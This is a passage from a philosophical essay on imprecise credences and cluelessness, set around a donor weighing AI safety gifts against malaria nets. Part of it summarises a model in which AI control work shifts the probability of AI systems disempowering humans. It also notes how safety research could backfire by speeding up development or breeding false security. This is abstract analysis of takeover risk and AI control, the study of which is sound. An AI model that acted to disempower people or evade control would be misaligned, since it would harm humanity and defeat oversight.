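Taking both bets gains $5 whatever the weather. A person with a precise credence accepts A if her credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she always accepts at least one. Maximality allows a person with the range from 10% to 80% to refuse A and then refuse B, passing up the sure $5. This differs from a Dutch book, in which a person accepts bets that together guarantee a loss.

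Something similar could happen to a donor. Suppose the careful AI developer and the campaign for a pause ask Shivani for money in successive months, and the effects of the two gifts are additive. On either of the two functions in the earlier example, one gift saves 30 lives and the other leads to 10 deaths, so supporting both saves a net 20 lives. But she may refuse both requests if she considers them separately.

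Elga considers several ways to rule out the double refusal. Under the midpoint rule, someone with a range from 10% to 80% bets as though her credence were 45%. She then values a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which brings back the precision she wanted to avoid. Under another proposal, refusing Bet A narrows her credence to between 60% and 80%, so she accepts Bet B. But then putting on a rain poncho could make a person more confident of rain, although she has learned nothing about the weather.

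She might instead keep her credence and plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. When Sally considers B, the possible payments are the same whether or not she has refused A, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept B in one case and not the other. He makes the same objection to a rule that judges whole sequences of choices.

Elga (2012) later withdrew part of his argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. He explains that a person who follows maximin expected value and foresees her own choices will accept both bets. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because B's lowest expected value is negative, and she will gain nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because adding B turns a possible expected loss into a certain $5. Foreseeing this, she accepts A. In *Subjective Probabilities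 Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler argues that at least one imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that we can escape the argument by treating an imprecise credence as a case of vagueness, like the boundary between bald and not bald.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer Elga more directly, arguing that his assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. They accept decision rules that permit the double refusal without recommending it. They also note that Elga's reasoning would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion. If Shivani sees both requests coming, she can consider them together and support both. A donor with ranges who judges every request separately can still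 lose the 20 lives, so she has a reason to plan ahead that a donor with precise probabilities doesn't have.

### A coin that widens a credence

The philosopher Roger White describes a case in which learning something makes a precise credence imprecise. You know nothing about a claim X, but White knows whether it is true. He takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. He paints over the coin's own markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 1/2.

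The coin lands with "X" on top. This happens if X is true and the coin landed heads, or if X is false and it landed tails. For a function that gives X the probability x, the new probability of heads is

½x ÷ [½x + ½(1 − x)] = x

You know nothing about X, so your functions give x every value from 0 to 1, and your credence in heads now covers that whole range. If "not X" had landed on top, the new probability would have been 1 − x, which covers the same range. Philosophers call this widening "dilation". White objects that the writing seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. He adds that if you know your credence will soon range from 0 to 1 whatever you see, it should already have that range.

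The Stanford Encyclopedia's reply is that the writing is relevant under every function except the one that gives X exactly 1/2. If a function gives X a probability of 0.9, its probability for heads moves to 0.9 when "X" lands on top and to 0.1 when "not X" does, and these average to 1/2, as they should. The two outcomes leave you with the same range for heads but different sets of functions. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that evidence can make people less opinionated in much the same way under a broader class of theories, so giving up imprecise credences would not remove the phenomenon.

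Dilation does have a practical drawback under some decision rules. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 for heads costs 40 cents. Before you see the coin, the ticket has an expected gain of 10 cents. Afterwards, the expected gain ranges from −40 to 60 cents, so if you follow maximin you will refuse the ticket. You would therefore pay up to 10 cents not to look. A donor who follows the same rule might turn down free research on AI safety, although people who are uncertain are usually advised to do more research.

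### Starting from 0 to 1

Someone with a wide enough range of credences can't learn from evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and you want to know which. Each head is nine times as likely with the 90% coin, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by nine. The table compares three starting credences that you have the 90% coin.

| Starting credence | After 3 heads in a row | After 10 heads in a row |
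|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9986 | 0.9999999997 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 0.99999 | above 0.9999999 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The last row never changes, a result philosophers call belief inertia. Ten heads multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion, but some functions in the set started with odds far below one in 3.5 billion. For any final probability, some function started low enough to end there.

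Walley thought it natural that a person who starts with no information about a question ends with none, and pointed out that ranges only slightly narrower than 0 to 1 can give sensible results. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that a range of 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Others suggest dropping the probability functions that gave very low probability to what actually happened.

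These replies work for the coin, but they make it harder to say where the range comes from. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes the view that a representor should include every function compatible with the evidence. On that view, a function that starts at 10⁻¹² should be included if it is compatible with the evidence. Leaving it out to make learning possible brings back some of the arbitrariness that ranges were supposed to avoid.

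Lewis sees a similar problem with less extreme ranges when evidence is scarce. Suppose Shivani's credence that an AI grant does more good than harm runs from 0.01 to 0.99, and the grant doing good would make all the evidence she can ever hope to get ten times as likely. That evidence would shift her range only to 0.09–0.999, while a precise credence of 0.5 would rise to 0.91. On questions about the distant future, a few credence functions that barely move can keep two options incomparable for as long as anyone studies them. A defender of ranges may think this is the right response to weak evidence, but then she can't promise Shivani that more research will give her an answer.

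### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which a person is willing to make, that leaves her worse off than when she started. In the earlier example, the AI grant was worth −10 to 30 lives, depending on the probability function, the improved grant was worth one more life on every function, and the nets were worth 3. Suppose Shivani starts with the improved grant. Maximality permits her to trade it for the nets, and then to trade the nets for the original grant. She ends up with a grant worth one life less, on every function, than the one she started with.

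The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational people never treat options as incomparable. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what lies ahead and not on how one got there. If Shivani rejects that principle, she can take into account that she gave up the improved grant and refuse the original. DiGiovanni cites Bradley and Steele in support, along with the philosopher Johanna Thoma's 2024 response to money pump arguments in general.

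Elga's objection about Sally relies on the same thought about past choices. That thought is hard to give up if saving lives is all that matters, since the nets and the original grant do exactly as much good whether or not Shivani ever held the improved grant. A defender of ranges has to say that judging a series of choices as a whole can be rational. That seems easier to accept than inventing a precise comparison between a grant and nets.

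### Opaque boxes and shared lotteries

Thornley's lotteries raised the question of whether people should have a preference that they know they will lose once they see the result. The philosopher Caspar Hare had asked the same question about opaque boxes in *Take the Sugar* (2010). Suppose two prizes are incomparable, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change that. A fair coin decides which prize goes in the left box and which in the right. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Should you take the left box?

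Both boxes give you an even chance of each prize, and the left one has an extra dollar, so it seems clearly better. Yet you know that however the coin landed, you would have no preference between the contents if you looked inside. Some philosophers think you should defer to this better-informed view and may therefore take either box.

In *Share the Sugar* (2024), later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears develop the puzzle into an argument against incomparable values. They note that the deferential answer conflicts with stochastic dominance, which favours the left box. But they rely on a weaker principle, Negative Dominance, under which one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. You can prefer the left box without violating this principle, since a prize with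 a dollar is better than the same prize without it.

In one example, a fair coin determines which of two people gets an artist's life and which gets a banker's. The two lives are incomparable, and they remain so even if the artist's life becomes slightly better.

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Artist | Banker | Improved artist | Banker |
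| Second person | Banker | Artist | Improved artist | Banker |

For each person, Lottery 2 replaces an even chance of an artist's life with an even chance of a better one, and leaves the chance of a banker's life unchanged. It is therefore better for both people, and seems better overall. But every outcome of Lottery 1 contains one artist and one banker, while every outcome of Lottery 2 contains either two artists or two bankers. If the lives are incomparable, so are the outcomes of the two lotteries, and Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 is not better. Tarsney and colleagues prove that, with some modest further assumptions, we have to give up the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall, the claim that the lives are incomparable, or Negative Dominance.

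The proof concerns incomparable outcomes, so it doesn't apply directly to imprecise credences. Shivani can compare any two numbers of lives saved, but she can't compare some of her options because she doesn't know how likely those numbers are. We can still build a similar case. A coin decides which of two boxes holds a gift to the careful developer and which holds a gift to the pause campaign, and we then add one life to the left box. The left box is worth 11 lives on either function and the right box 10, so maximality requires her to take the left. After opening both boxes, she would have no preference.

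Anyone who uses maximality has therefore already given up deferring to her better-informed self in such cases. Tarsney and colleagues think that people who believe in incomparable values should similarly reject Negative Dominance, especially if they regard incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings. DiGiovanni replies to arguments from deference that the principles don't show which option has better expected consequences on the evidence we have, so they can't justify an impartial preference. That reply seems right when neither option is better on every function, but it isn't needed for the boxes, because the left box is better on every function.

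### The Learning Trap

*The Learning Trap* (2026), an entry in the competition on cluelessness, tested ranges with computer simulations. It is a forum submission, not a peer-reviewed paper. According to its authorship note, Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote all of the text and code and designed the simulations. Dan, the software engineer who submitted it, chose the line of argument from several the model proposed and directed the work. He reports that he read the code and reproduced the results.

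The main simulation has ten projects, about half of which do harm, and a safe option worth zero. At each of 500 steps, an agent picks one option and, if it picks a project, gets a noisy signal of that project's value. The precise agent starts with a single probability distribution for the projects' values. Two other agents have the same wide set of distributions but follow different rules. The defaulter tries a project only if its estimated value is above zero on every distribution. The free-picker chooses at random among all the options that maximality permits. A fourth agent picks projects at random throughout.

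| Agent | Average total value over 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Precise agent | about 661 |
| Free-picker | about 670 |
| Defaulter | 0 |
| Random choice of projects | near 0 |

The difference between 661 and 670 is within the noise. The defaulter did not act in any run. Its lowest estimate for every project started below zero, and it never gathered the evidence that could have raised those estimates. The free-picker started with eleven permissible options, had fewer than two on average by step 100, and had one at the end. So in this setting the harm came from treating the safe option as the default, not from having a range.

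In another simulation, an agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values and gets no feedback. Over 200,000 trials, choosing by a precise best guess did no better than tossing a coin. This follows from the set-up, because the program generated the guesses independently of the true values. Lewis would deny that our guesses about long-run effects are independent of the true values.

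The last model needs only arithmetic. A familiar field of work yields 1 unit per step. An unfamiliar one yields 2 units per step if it turns out well, and otherwise causes a single loss of 50, after which the agent goes back to the familiar field. Over T steps, exploring gains T units in the good case and costs about 51 in the bad case, counting the lost step. If the good case has probability p, exploring is better when

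pT > 51(1 − p)

The break-even probability is 0.84 for 10 steps, 0.34 for 100 and 0.09 for 500. An agent whose credence in the good case runs from 0.15 to 0.9 should explore if it has 500 steps, because exploring is better on every probability function in that range. *The Learning Trap* concludes that policies can be comparable even when single acts are not.

DiGiovanni objected in the comments that we don't know T, the number of steps. At the lowest credence of 0.15, exploring is better only if there are more than 289 steps. If Shivani's beliefs allow for both 100 steps and 500, exploring is better under some functions and staying put is better under others, so the two policies are incomparable again. He also pointed out that the argument requires becoming aware of all the considerations that could reverse the verdict, which is much harder than becoming aware of some new ones. He denied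 ever recommending inaction as a default, since a person can still choose on other moral grounds. Dan accepted the point about the default and thought the remaining disagreement was about how much we can learn.

The defaulter's failure is a warning to anyone who waits for unanimity before trying anything, but a simulation like this can only show how a rule behaves in a world where the builder has supplied the true values and the probabilities that generate them. It can't show that our world is similar. In the main simulation, the imprecise agents' set included the distribution that produced the true values, so they never faced a possibility they hadn't considered. Averaging an agent's results over many simulated worlds also requires deciding how often each kind of world occurs, which means choosing a precise distribution. DiGiovanni makes this objection to tests of "better decisions" in general.

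The simulations support a donor trying AI safety projects whose results she can observe, such as a test of whether a new technique catches deceptive behaviour in a model. They don't help her decide whether catching such behaviour makes a future of 10¹⁵ people more likely, because she will never get feedback on that.

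## Models of the long-run effects of AI safety work

Shivani gets no feedback on the distant future, so she has to rely on a model of how her gift could affect it. The ways of doing harm that the model includes determine whether a realistic range of values extends below zero, as the made-up range of −10 to 30 lives did.

### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Some ignorance about consequences is harmless. The second at which Shivani clicks "donate" may change who is born centuries from now, and one of those people could be a tyrant. But she has no more reason to expect a tyrant if she clicks at one second than if she clicks at the next, so these possibilities cancel out when she calculates expected value.

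Mogensen retells a story about Johann Kühberger, who reportedly said that he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. The rescue may have led to millions of deaths. But Kühberger had no evidence that this child was more likely than any other to become a dictator, so that possibility gave him no reason to let the boy drown.

Greaves argued in 2016 that many important choices lack this symmetry. She used the term "complex cluelessness" for cases in which we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. A grant for AI safety research is such a case. It might produce a technique that makes AI systems safer, but the technique might also make them more profitable and so speed up their development. Both effects would come from the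 funded research, and they need not be equally large.

### From malaria nets to AI safety

Greaves's example was malaria nets, and Mogensen's comparison with the Make-A-Wish Foundation builds on it. Granting a wish costs about $7,500, so Shivani's $10,000 would pay for one, while the same money spent on nets would save 2.9 lives. Saving children's lives may enlarge the population, but parents who expect their children to survive also tend to have fewer. Studies differ on whether the fall in births offsets all of the deaths averted or only some. Even if we knew the effect on population, we would still have to decide whether it was good. More people may put more strain on the environment but may also produce more inventions.

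With 10¹⁵ future lives at stake, the wish has the higher expected value if, through these effects, the nets raise extinction risk by just 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ more than the wish does. Mogensen thinks our evidence is too weak to rule out every probability function on which this happens, so maximality permits Shivani to pay for the wish.

Mogensen has a similar worry about AI safety work, even though such work aims directly at existential risk. Its effects unfold over periods too long to observe, so donors have to rely on intuitive conjectures, which he thinks have a poor record in areas where people can check them. Weak evidence of success is enough to cause the problem, even without any evidence of harm, because a gift to AI safety work may then be worth less than the nets on some reasonable probability function.

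Mogensen is nonetheless inclined to believe that the usual priorities of effective altruists are correct. But he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

### The unawareness argument

Mogensen's donor has a list of possible effects and can't weigh them. DiGiovanni argues that we also lack an adequate list. He made the case in a series of posts in 2025, and in *Cluelessness* he restates it as three premises:

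- The normative premise is that an impartial altruist is justified in preferring A to B only if she can expect an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences of both acts, to give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems sensible.
- The conceptual premise is that if we understand the consequences too coarsely, we can't expect our idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. Neither a precise expected value nor a best guess fills the gap.
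- The empirical premise is that we understand the consequences of every pair of acts this coarsely.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds. Shivani could still buy nets out of compassion for the children who would sleep under them.

DiGiovanni supports the empirical premise partly by pointing to how little we know about the mechanisms involved, such as how civilisation would develop after people settled space. He also points to how many times altruists have discovered a consideration that reversed their view of a policy. For example, early warnings about AI may have backfired by encouraging people to found AI companies. Greaves and MacAskill raise the same worry by imagining longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, because they couldn't have foreseen how much science would matter.

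DiGiovanni turns coarse understanding into a range of expected values by starting with broad hypotheses, such as "misaligned AI takes over", plus a catch-all for everything nobody has thought of. Each hypothesis covers many possible worlds, some much better than others. We imagine rough versions of those worlds and give each a value. We can't say how likely each version is, so we use a set of probability distributions over them. Each distribution gives the act one expected value, and together they give a range. A donor with a precise credence in an AI takeover could still get a range, because she doesn't know which kind of takeover to expect.

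### A model of work on AI control

DiGiovanni applies this method to AI safety in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). His example is work on AI control, which develops ways to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have harmful aims. He assumes that civilisation will soon settle into one of a few lasting states, and that work on AI control matters mainly because it changes how likely each one is.

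| Lasting state | Change in its probability | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems disempower humans and settle space | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Relatively benevolent humans settle space | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans settle space | whatever balances the other changes | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The changes must add up to zero, because making one state less likely makes others more likely. To find the effect of the work, we multiply each change by the value of its state and add the results. In one of DiGiovanni's cases, the probability of the AI state falls by 0.02. Half of that goes to benevolent humans, 0.001 goes to malevolent humans, and the rest goes to the catch-all. If the values of the four states, in the order of the table, are 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the total is

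−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = 0.0058

He then changes the value of the benevolent human future to 0.2, and the total becomes −0.0122. Two more comparisons use different starting values.

| What he varies | Beneficial case | Harmful case |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the benevolent human future | 2, for a total of 0.0058 | 0.2, for a total of −0.0122 |
| Change in the probability of the AI state | falls by 0.005, for a total of 0.0005 | rises by 0.005, for a total of −0.0045 |
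| Where the probability taken from the AI state goes | all to benevolent humans, for a total of 0.0010 | a fifth to benevolent humans and the rest to the catch-all, for a total of −0.0003 |

The totals turn negative well before values reach those in the harmful cases, which look extreme. In the first comparison, the work does harm whenever the benevolent human future is worth less than 1.42, which is twice the value of the AI future. The threshold is this high because only half of the probability taken from the AI state goes to benevolent humans, and nearly all the rest goes to outcomes worth nothing.

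In the second comparison, the AI state is worth 0 and the catch-all is worth 0.5. If the changes for the two human states stay fixed, the work must lower the probability of the AI state by more than 0.004 to do any good, because the work also makes the more valuable catch-all less likely. In the third comparison, at least 37.5% of the probability taken from the AI state has to go to benevolent humans.

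Shivani's $10,000 would change these probabilities far less, but dividing every change by the same number doesn't affect the sign of the total. Suppose we scale the first comparison down until the probability of the AI state falls by 10⁻¹⁰, and let one unit of value be 10¹⁵ good lives. The gift is then worth 29,000 lives in the beneficial case and −61,000 in the harmful one.

DiGiovanni says that he pulled the numbers out of thin air, and that this is his point, because he thinks nobody has reason to use narrower ranges. His model shows that ranges this wide include harm, but it can't show that a reasonable person's ranges must be this wide. It also assumes that the values of the different states vary independently, which they may not, because some facts affect several of them. For example, if minds can flourish in space, both the human future and the AI future would be more valuable. A model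 that included such links might exclude the combination of 0.7 for AI systems and 0.2 for benevolent humans. DiGiovanni calls his model illustrative and invites more detailed ones.

### How safety work could do harm

Research on keeping AI systems under control can also make them more useful, which gives companies a reason to build more powerful ones sooner. If Shivani's gift lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁰ directly but raises it by 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ through faster development, the net effect is an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Researchers can study part of this effect by checking whether companies use the results of safety research to improve their products.

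*False security.* A company that adopts control measures may become complacent and release misaligned systems it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a technique makes each risky release 20% less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the company responds by making 30% more risky releases. If the risks are small, the total risk rises by about 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Unlike faster development, this harm depends mainly on what managers believe about the technique, so being honest about its limits might prevent it.

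Preventing extinction does harm if the people who survive create more misery than happiness. Suppose that a good future would contain 10¹⁵ happy lives, and a bad one 10¹⁵ lives as bad as the happy ones are good. If a surviving future has probability q of being good, a donation that lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁰ is worth 100,000 × (2q − 1) happy lives in expectation. That is 20,000 lives if q is 60% and −20,000 if q is 40%.

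With a precise credence, Shivani needs q to be only slightly above 50.001% for the gift to be better than buying nets. But she can be unsure whether the future will be good without having a credence of exactly 50%. If her representor includes both 40% and 60%, she can't say whether preventing extinction is better than buying nets. She might then prefer safety work that also makes the future more likely to be good if humanity survives, such as research on how to give AI systems humane values.

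The long-run effect of preventing human extinction depends partly on what other civilisations would do with the same resources. If humans died out, aliens might eventually settle the stars that humans would have settled. If the aliens would use the resources about as well as humans, preventing extinction adds only the value created before they would have arrived. If they would use them much better, preventing extinction could do harm. An AI takeover differs from extinction because AI systems that settle space might keep the aliens out too. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on which catastrophe the safety work prevents.

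DiGiovanni also describes how a gift can do harm by drawing people away from other work. Suppose Shivani funds a project that saves 30 lives under some probability function, and this persuades someone else to drop a project that would have saved 40. Under that function, 10 fewer lives are saved because of her gift. This can happen even if the other project does harm under different functions, so that Shivani would not have judged it better than doing nothing.

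### When the effects of a gift fade

A gift's influence may also fade over time. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether this could make the far future matter less to a donor than the near future. He imagines a philanthropist with $1 million to spend either on public health in poor countries or on lowering existential risk. He measures value in units of 10,000 years of healthy life, roughly what the money could buy through public health.

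Tarsney assumes that the grant slightly raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. The benefit lasts until an event makes the grant irrelevant. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation the grant had saved, or a new intelligent species could evolve, or aliens arrive, to replace a civilisation that had died out. If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), which falls towards zero as t grows.

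Tarsney's first model assumes that humans settle other stars at a constant speed, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. His second assumes that they stay in the solar system and their population stops growing. He chooses most of the parameter values to be unfavourable to longtermism.

| Quantity | Tarsney's main value |
|---|---|
| Increase in the probability of survival from $1 million | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
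| Value created on Earth each year | that of 6 billion people |
| Value created around each settled star each year | that of 300 million people |
| Speed of settlement | one tenth of the speed of light |
| Start of settlement | 1,000 years from now |
| End of the period counted | 10¹⁴ years with settlement, 500 million without |

To get the first figure, he assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if it did nothing else for all that time. A grant of $1 million would pay for 20,000 of the roughly 10¹⁶ hours of work available, or two trillionths, and so would raise the chance of survival by two trillionths of a percentage point, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A grant of $10,000 would raise it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is 500,000 times smaller than Shivani's estimate of 10⁻¹⁰.

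Without settlement, as long as r is well above one in 500 million, the grant's value is approximately

(increase in the probability of survival) × (value per year) ÷ r

With settlement, r matters much more because a lower rate gives civilisation more time both to reach new stars and to use them. Over much of the range, dividing r by ten makes the grant about ten thousand times more valuable. The table shows the results as multiples of what the public health programmes achieve.

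| Events per year that make the grant irrelevant | Value if humans stay near Earth | Value if they settle space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With settlement, lowering existential risk beats public health if these events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. Without settlement, they would have to happen less often than about once every 83 million years. Tarsney finds the first condition plausible but not obvious and the second extremely demanding.

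The second condition is much easier to meet with less cautious inputs. If $1 million raised the probability of survival by 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system supported a hundred times as much value as today, one event about every 170 years would be rare enough. Shivani's figure of 10⁻¹⁰ for $10,000, equivalent to 10⁻⁸ for $1 million, gives the same threshold even if the population never grows.

Because a donor is unsure of every input, Tarsney doesn't think she should choose a single value for each. He assigns at least a one-in-a-thousand probability to humans settling space. If they do, he assigns at least the same probability to a rate of one event per million years or lower. With those two probabilities alone, the grant is worth about 47 units. When he also includes small probabilities of faster settlement and of stars that each support vast numbers of simulated minds, its value rises to 160 billion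 units.

One reviewer of the paper suggested that the probabilities of very fast settlement and simulated minds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The grant would still beat public health if the reviewer were right, because 47 units don't depend on either possibility. But the reviewer's number shows how widely careful people can disagree when they have no historical frequency or similar evidence to constrain their estimates.

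Tarsney concludes that someone who maximises expected value should favour lowering existential risk, but that on some plausible views of the future, the advantage of doing so depends on combinations of assumptions with a joint probability of perhaps 10⁻¹⁸ or less. A donor who thinks it permissible to ignore such tiny probabilities could reasonably prefer public health.

He also assumes precise probabilities and an intervention that the donor expects to help. Fading shrinks benefits and harms equally, so it cannot turn a benefit into a harm, but it does narrow the range of values that imprecise probabilities give. Suppose the grant might raise or lower the probability of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If humans settle space and there is one event every thousand years, the grant is worth between −0.00034 and 0.00034 units, so public health is better on every probability function. At one event every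 100,000 years, the range is about −33,000 to 33,000, and maximality permits either option.

If effects faded fast enough, Shivani could compare her options without knowing whether safety work helps or harms. The indirect effects of nets would fade too, leaving mainly the lives saved now. But she would have to be almost certain that no civilisation will ever be stable, because on Tarsney's figures even a one-in-a-million chance of a long-lasting, expanding civilisation can outweigh everything else. Her evidence about how fast effects fade is also poor. The rate depends partly on how often intelligent civilisations arise, and Tarsney cites an analysis in which plausible estimates of that span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

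### Replies to the unawareness argument

Thornley and Vinding deny that a wide range leaves a donor with no preference. There are also money-pump and deference arguments against incomparability itself. Other critics question whether unawareness produces such a wide range.

#### Unknown effects cancel

According to DiGiovanni, MacAskill and others reply that if Shivani has no idea whether the unknown effects of her gift are good or bad, perhaps she should treat them as cancelling out. Symmetry can justify a precise probability when we know that it holds. In an example that Mogensen takes from Joyce, every biased coin in an urn has a counterpart equally biased towards the other side, so someone who draws a coin at random should have a credence of exactly 1/2 that it will land heads. But nobody knows that the undiscovered effects of AI safety work come in matching pairs like this.

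DiGiovanni adds that a new discovery would remove the reason to expect undiscovered good and bad effects to cancel out exactly. If Shivani learns of a new way in which safety research backfires, she might suspect that the remaining undiscovered effects are also harmful, or she might think that she has now found the worst of them. A defender of precise credences can reply that she can expect the unknown effects to average zero today and still revise that estimate tomorrow. But people have already made many such discoveries about AI safety, so anyone who says the remaining effects average zero has to explain why those discoveries didn't move the average away from zero. Facts about AI can't fully settle this dispute, because it is partly about whether ignorance alone justifies treating opposite possibilities as equally likely.

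#### Intuition beats chance

Even a slight ability to tell good interventions from bad ones would be very valuable. Suppose Shivani judges that her gift lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁰, but she has a 51% chance of being right and the gift raises the risk by the same amount if she is wrong. The gift is still worth 2,000 lives in expectation.

Whether intuition has this ability is a factual question. DiGiovanni doubts that forecasting records answer it, partly because good forecasters cope with small variations on familiar mechanisms, while the long-run effects of AI may involve mechanisms unlike any they know. He suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where new considerations have often overturned earlier conclusions, and comparing the results with those from more settled fields. Finding methods that still worked well where such reversals were common would strengthen the case for trusting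 a best guess about AI. People would still have to decide how far to extend the result to the distant future, and DiGiovanni thinks any particular answer would be arbitrary.

#### Ordinary decisions face the same gaps

People are justified in eating sandwiches even though nobody can list everything that might follow. If unawareness doesn't prevent ordinary choices like this, it is unclear why it should prevent impartial ones. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. The missing details don't change the verdict on the sandwich, because we understand how food affects people and have eaten safely many times. We have neither that understanding nor a record of success for the total consequences of AI policy.

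*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in the 2026 competition on cluelessness, objects that it is unclear when we should stop trusting a best guess and start suspending judgement. There can still be clear cases on either side of a vague boundary. But the vagueness matters for AI safety work because many of its effects fall between clear cases such as a meal and the fate of the universe. Shivani may understand well enough how a grant affects a company's testing over the next two years, but hardly understand how that testing affects the next million years. Even if we established the facts about how well people understand each step, we would still have to judge how much understanding a justified preference requires, which isn't a factual matter.

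#### Unawareness is like ordinary uncertainty

Greaves and MacAskill give a more general defence in the 2025 version of their essay. As DiGiovanni summarises it, they argue that unawareness challenges precise expected values no more deeply than ordinary uncertainty does, because in both cases we lack information about the possible consequences and can still make trade-offs between them.

DiGiovanni thinks the two cases differ because under uncertainty we can still describe the outcomes precisely. Someone who bets on a die cares only about the number on top, so she doesn't need to know where on the table it will stop. An impartial altruist cares about the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so a label such as "AI takeover" groups together futures that she would value very differently. Greaves and MacAskill could answer that she should use an average value for the group. She would then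 need weights for the futures in it, including those she has never imagined, and DiGiovanni thinks any choice of weights is arbitrary. More facts about AI might narrow the range of reasonable weights, but whether she may choose one set from those that remain depends on the standard of justification we require.

Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable representor includes a value as low as 0.1 lives. DiGiovanni also thinks they badly understate how easily AI safety work could backfire. This disagreement is more about facts, because good evidence that safety research rarely speeds up AI development or makes companies complacent would raise the bottom of the range. That evidence would not show whether a surviving civilisation would be better than whatever might replace it.

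#### Some acts are obviously better

Other critics think it is obvious that some acts have better consequences than others, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni replies that we can't perceive which act has better total consequences. We can see that saving a child is good for the child, but a judgement about everything that follows depends on our beliefs about those effects, and he thinks the effects are too complex for intuition to weigh. No observation of AI could resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much weight to give an intuition against an argument.

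DiGiovanni points out that if his argument fails, what donors should do depends on how it fails. If they may set aside consequences they can't compare, they should arguably favour causes with nearer benefits. If they may rely on a best guess about all the consequences, they should consider even strange possibilities, including what aliens would do with the stars. And if his first two premises are correct but the third doesn't hold for a few cautious plans, such as saving money until the effects of AI are clearer, they should prefer those plans to popular projects whose justification depends on arbitrary numbers.

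## Choosing by the effects that can be compared

Even if Shivani can't compare the total consequences of two gifts, she may be sure that one is better for particular people. Many people think she should choose that gift and ignore the other consequences. To do so in a principled way, she has to divide up the consequences before she knows which gift the division will favour.

### Two ways of bracketing

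*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory of how to choose by the effects that can be compared. It divides an outcome's value among people or regions of space and time. Two options are comparable for a group if one is at least as good as the other for that group on every probability function in the representor. Bracketing sets aside the parts that make the total incomparable and bases the choice on the rest.

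Their first example is Mogensen's choice between nets and granting a sick child's wish. The numbers are made up.

| | Nets | Wish |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Child who wants a wish | 0 | 1 |
| The future, if resources run out | −100 | −100 |
| The future, if they don't | 50 | 50 |

The gifts affect the future only by changing the probability that resources run out. Suppose that probability is 30% with the wish and anywhere from 20% to 80% with the nets. The future is then worth 5 with the wish and between −70 and 20 with the nets. After adding the children, the wish is worth 6 and the nets between −60 and 30, so maximality permits either. Bracketing sets the future aside, and the nets win by 10 to 1. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30% instead of 20%. On that figure the nets are never better for the future than the wish, so the future is comparable after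 all and the example fails.)

The theory has two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, we compare the options for each person separately, drop everyone for whom they are incomparable, and add up the values for the others. In top-down bracketing, we look for groups of people for which the options are comparable but would stop being comparable if we added anyone else. An option wins if it is no worse than its rival for any of these groups and better for at least one.

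Both versions imply choosing the nets, but they differ on the next case, where the probability of a claim X ranges from 0 to 1.

| | Option A, X true | Option A, X false | Option B, X true | Option B, X false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second person | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Third person | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 20 | 20 |

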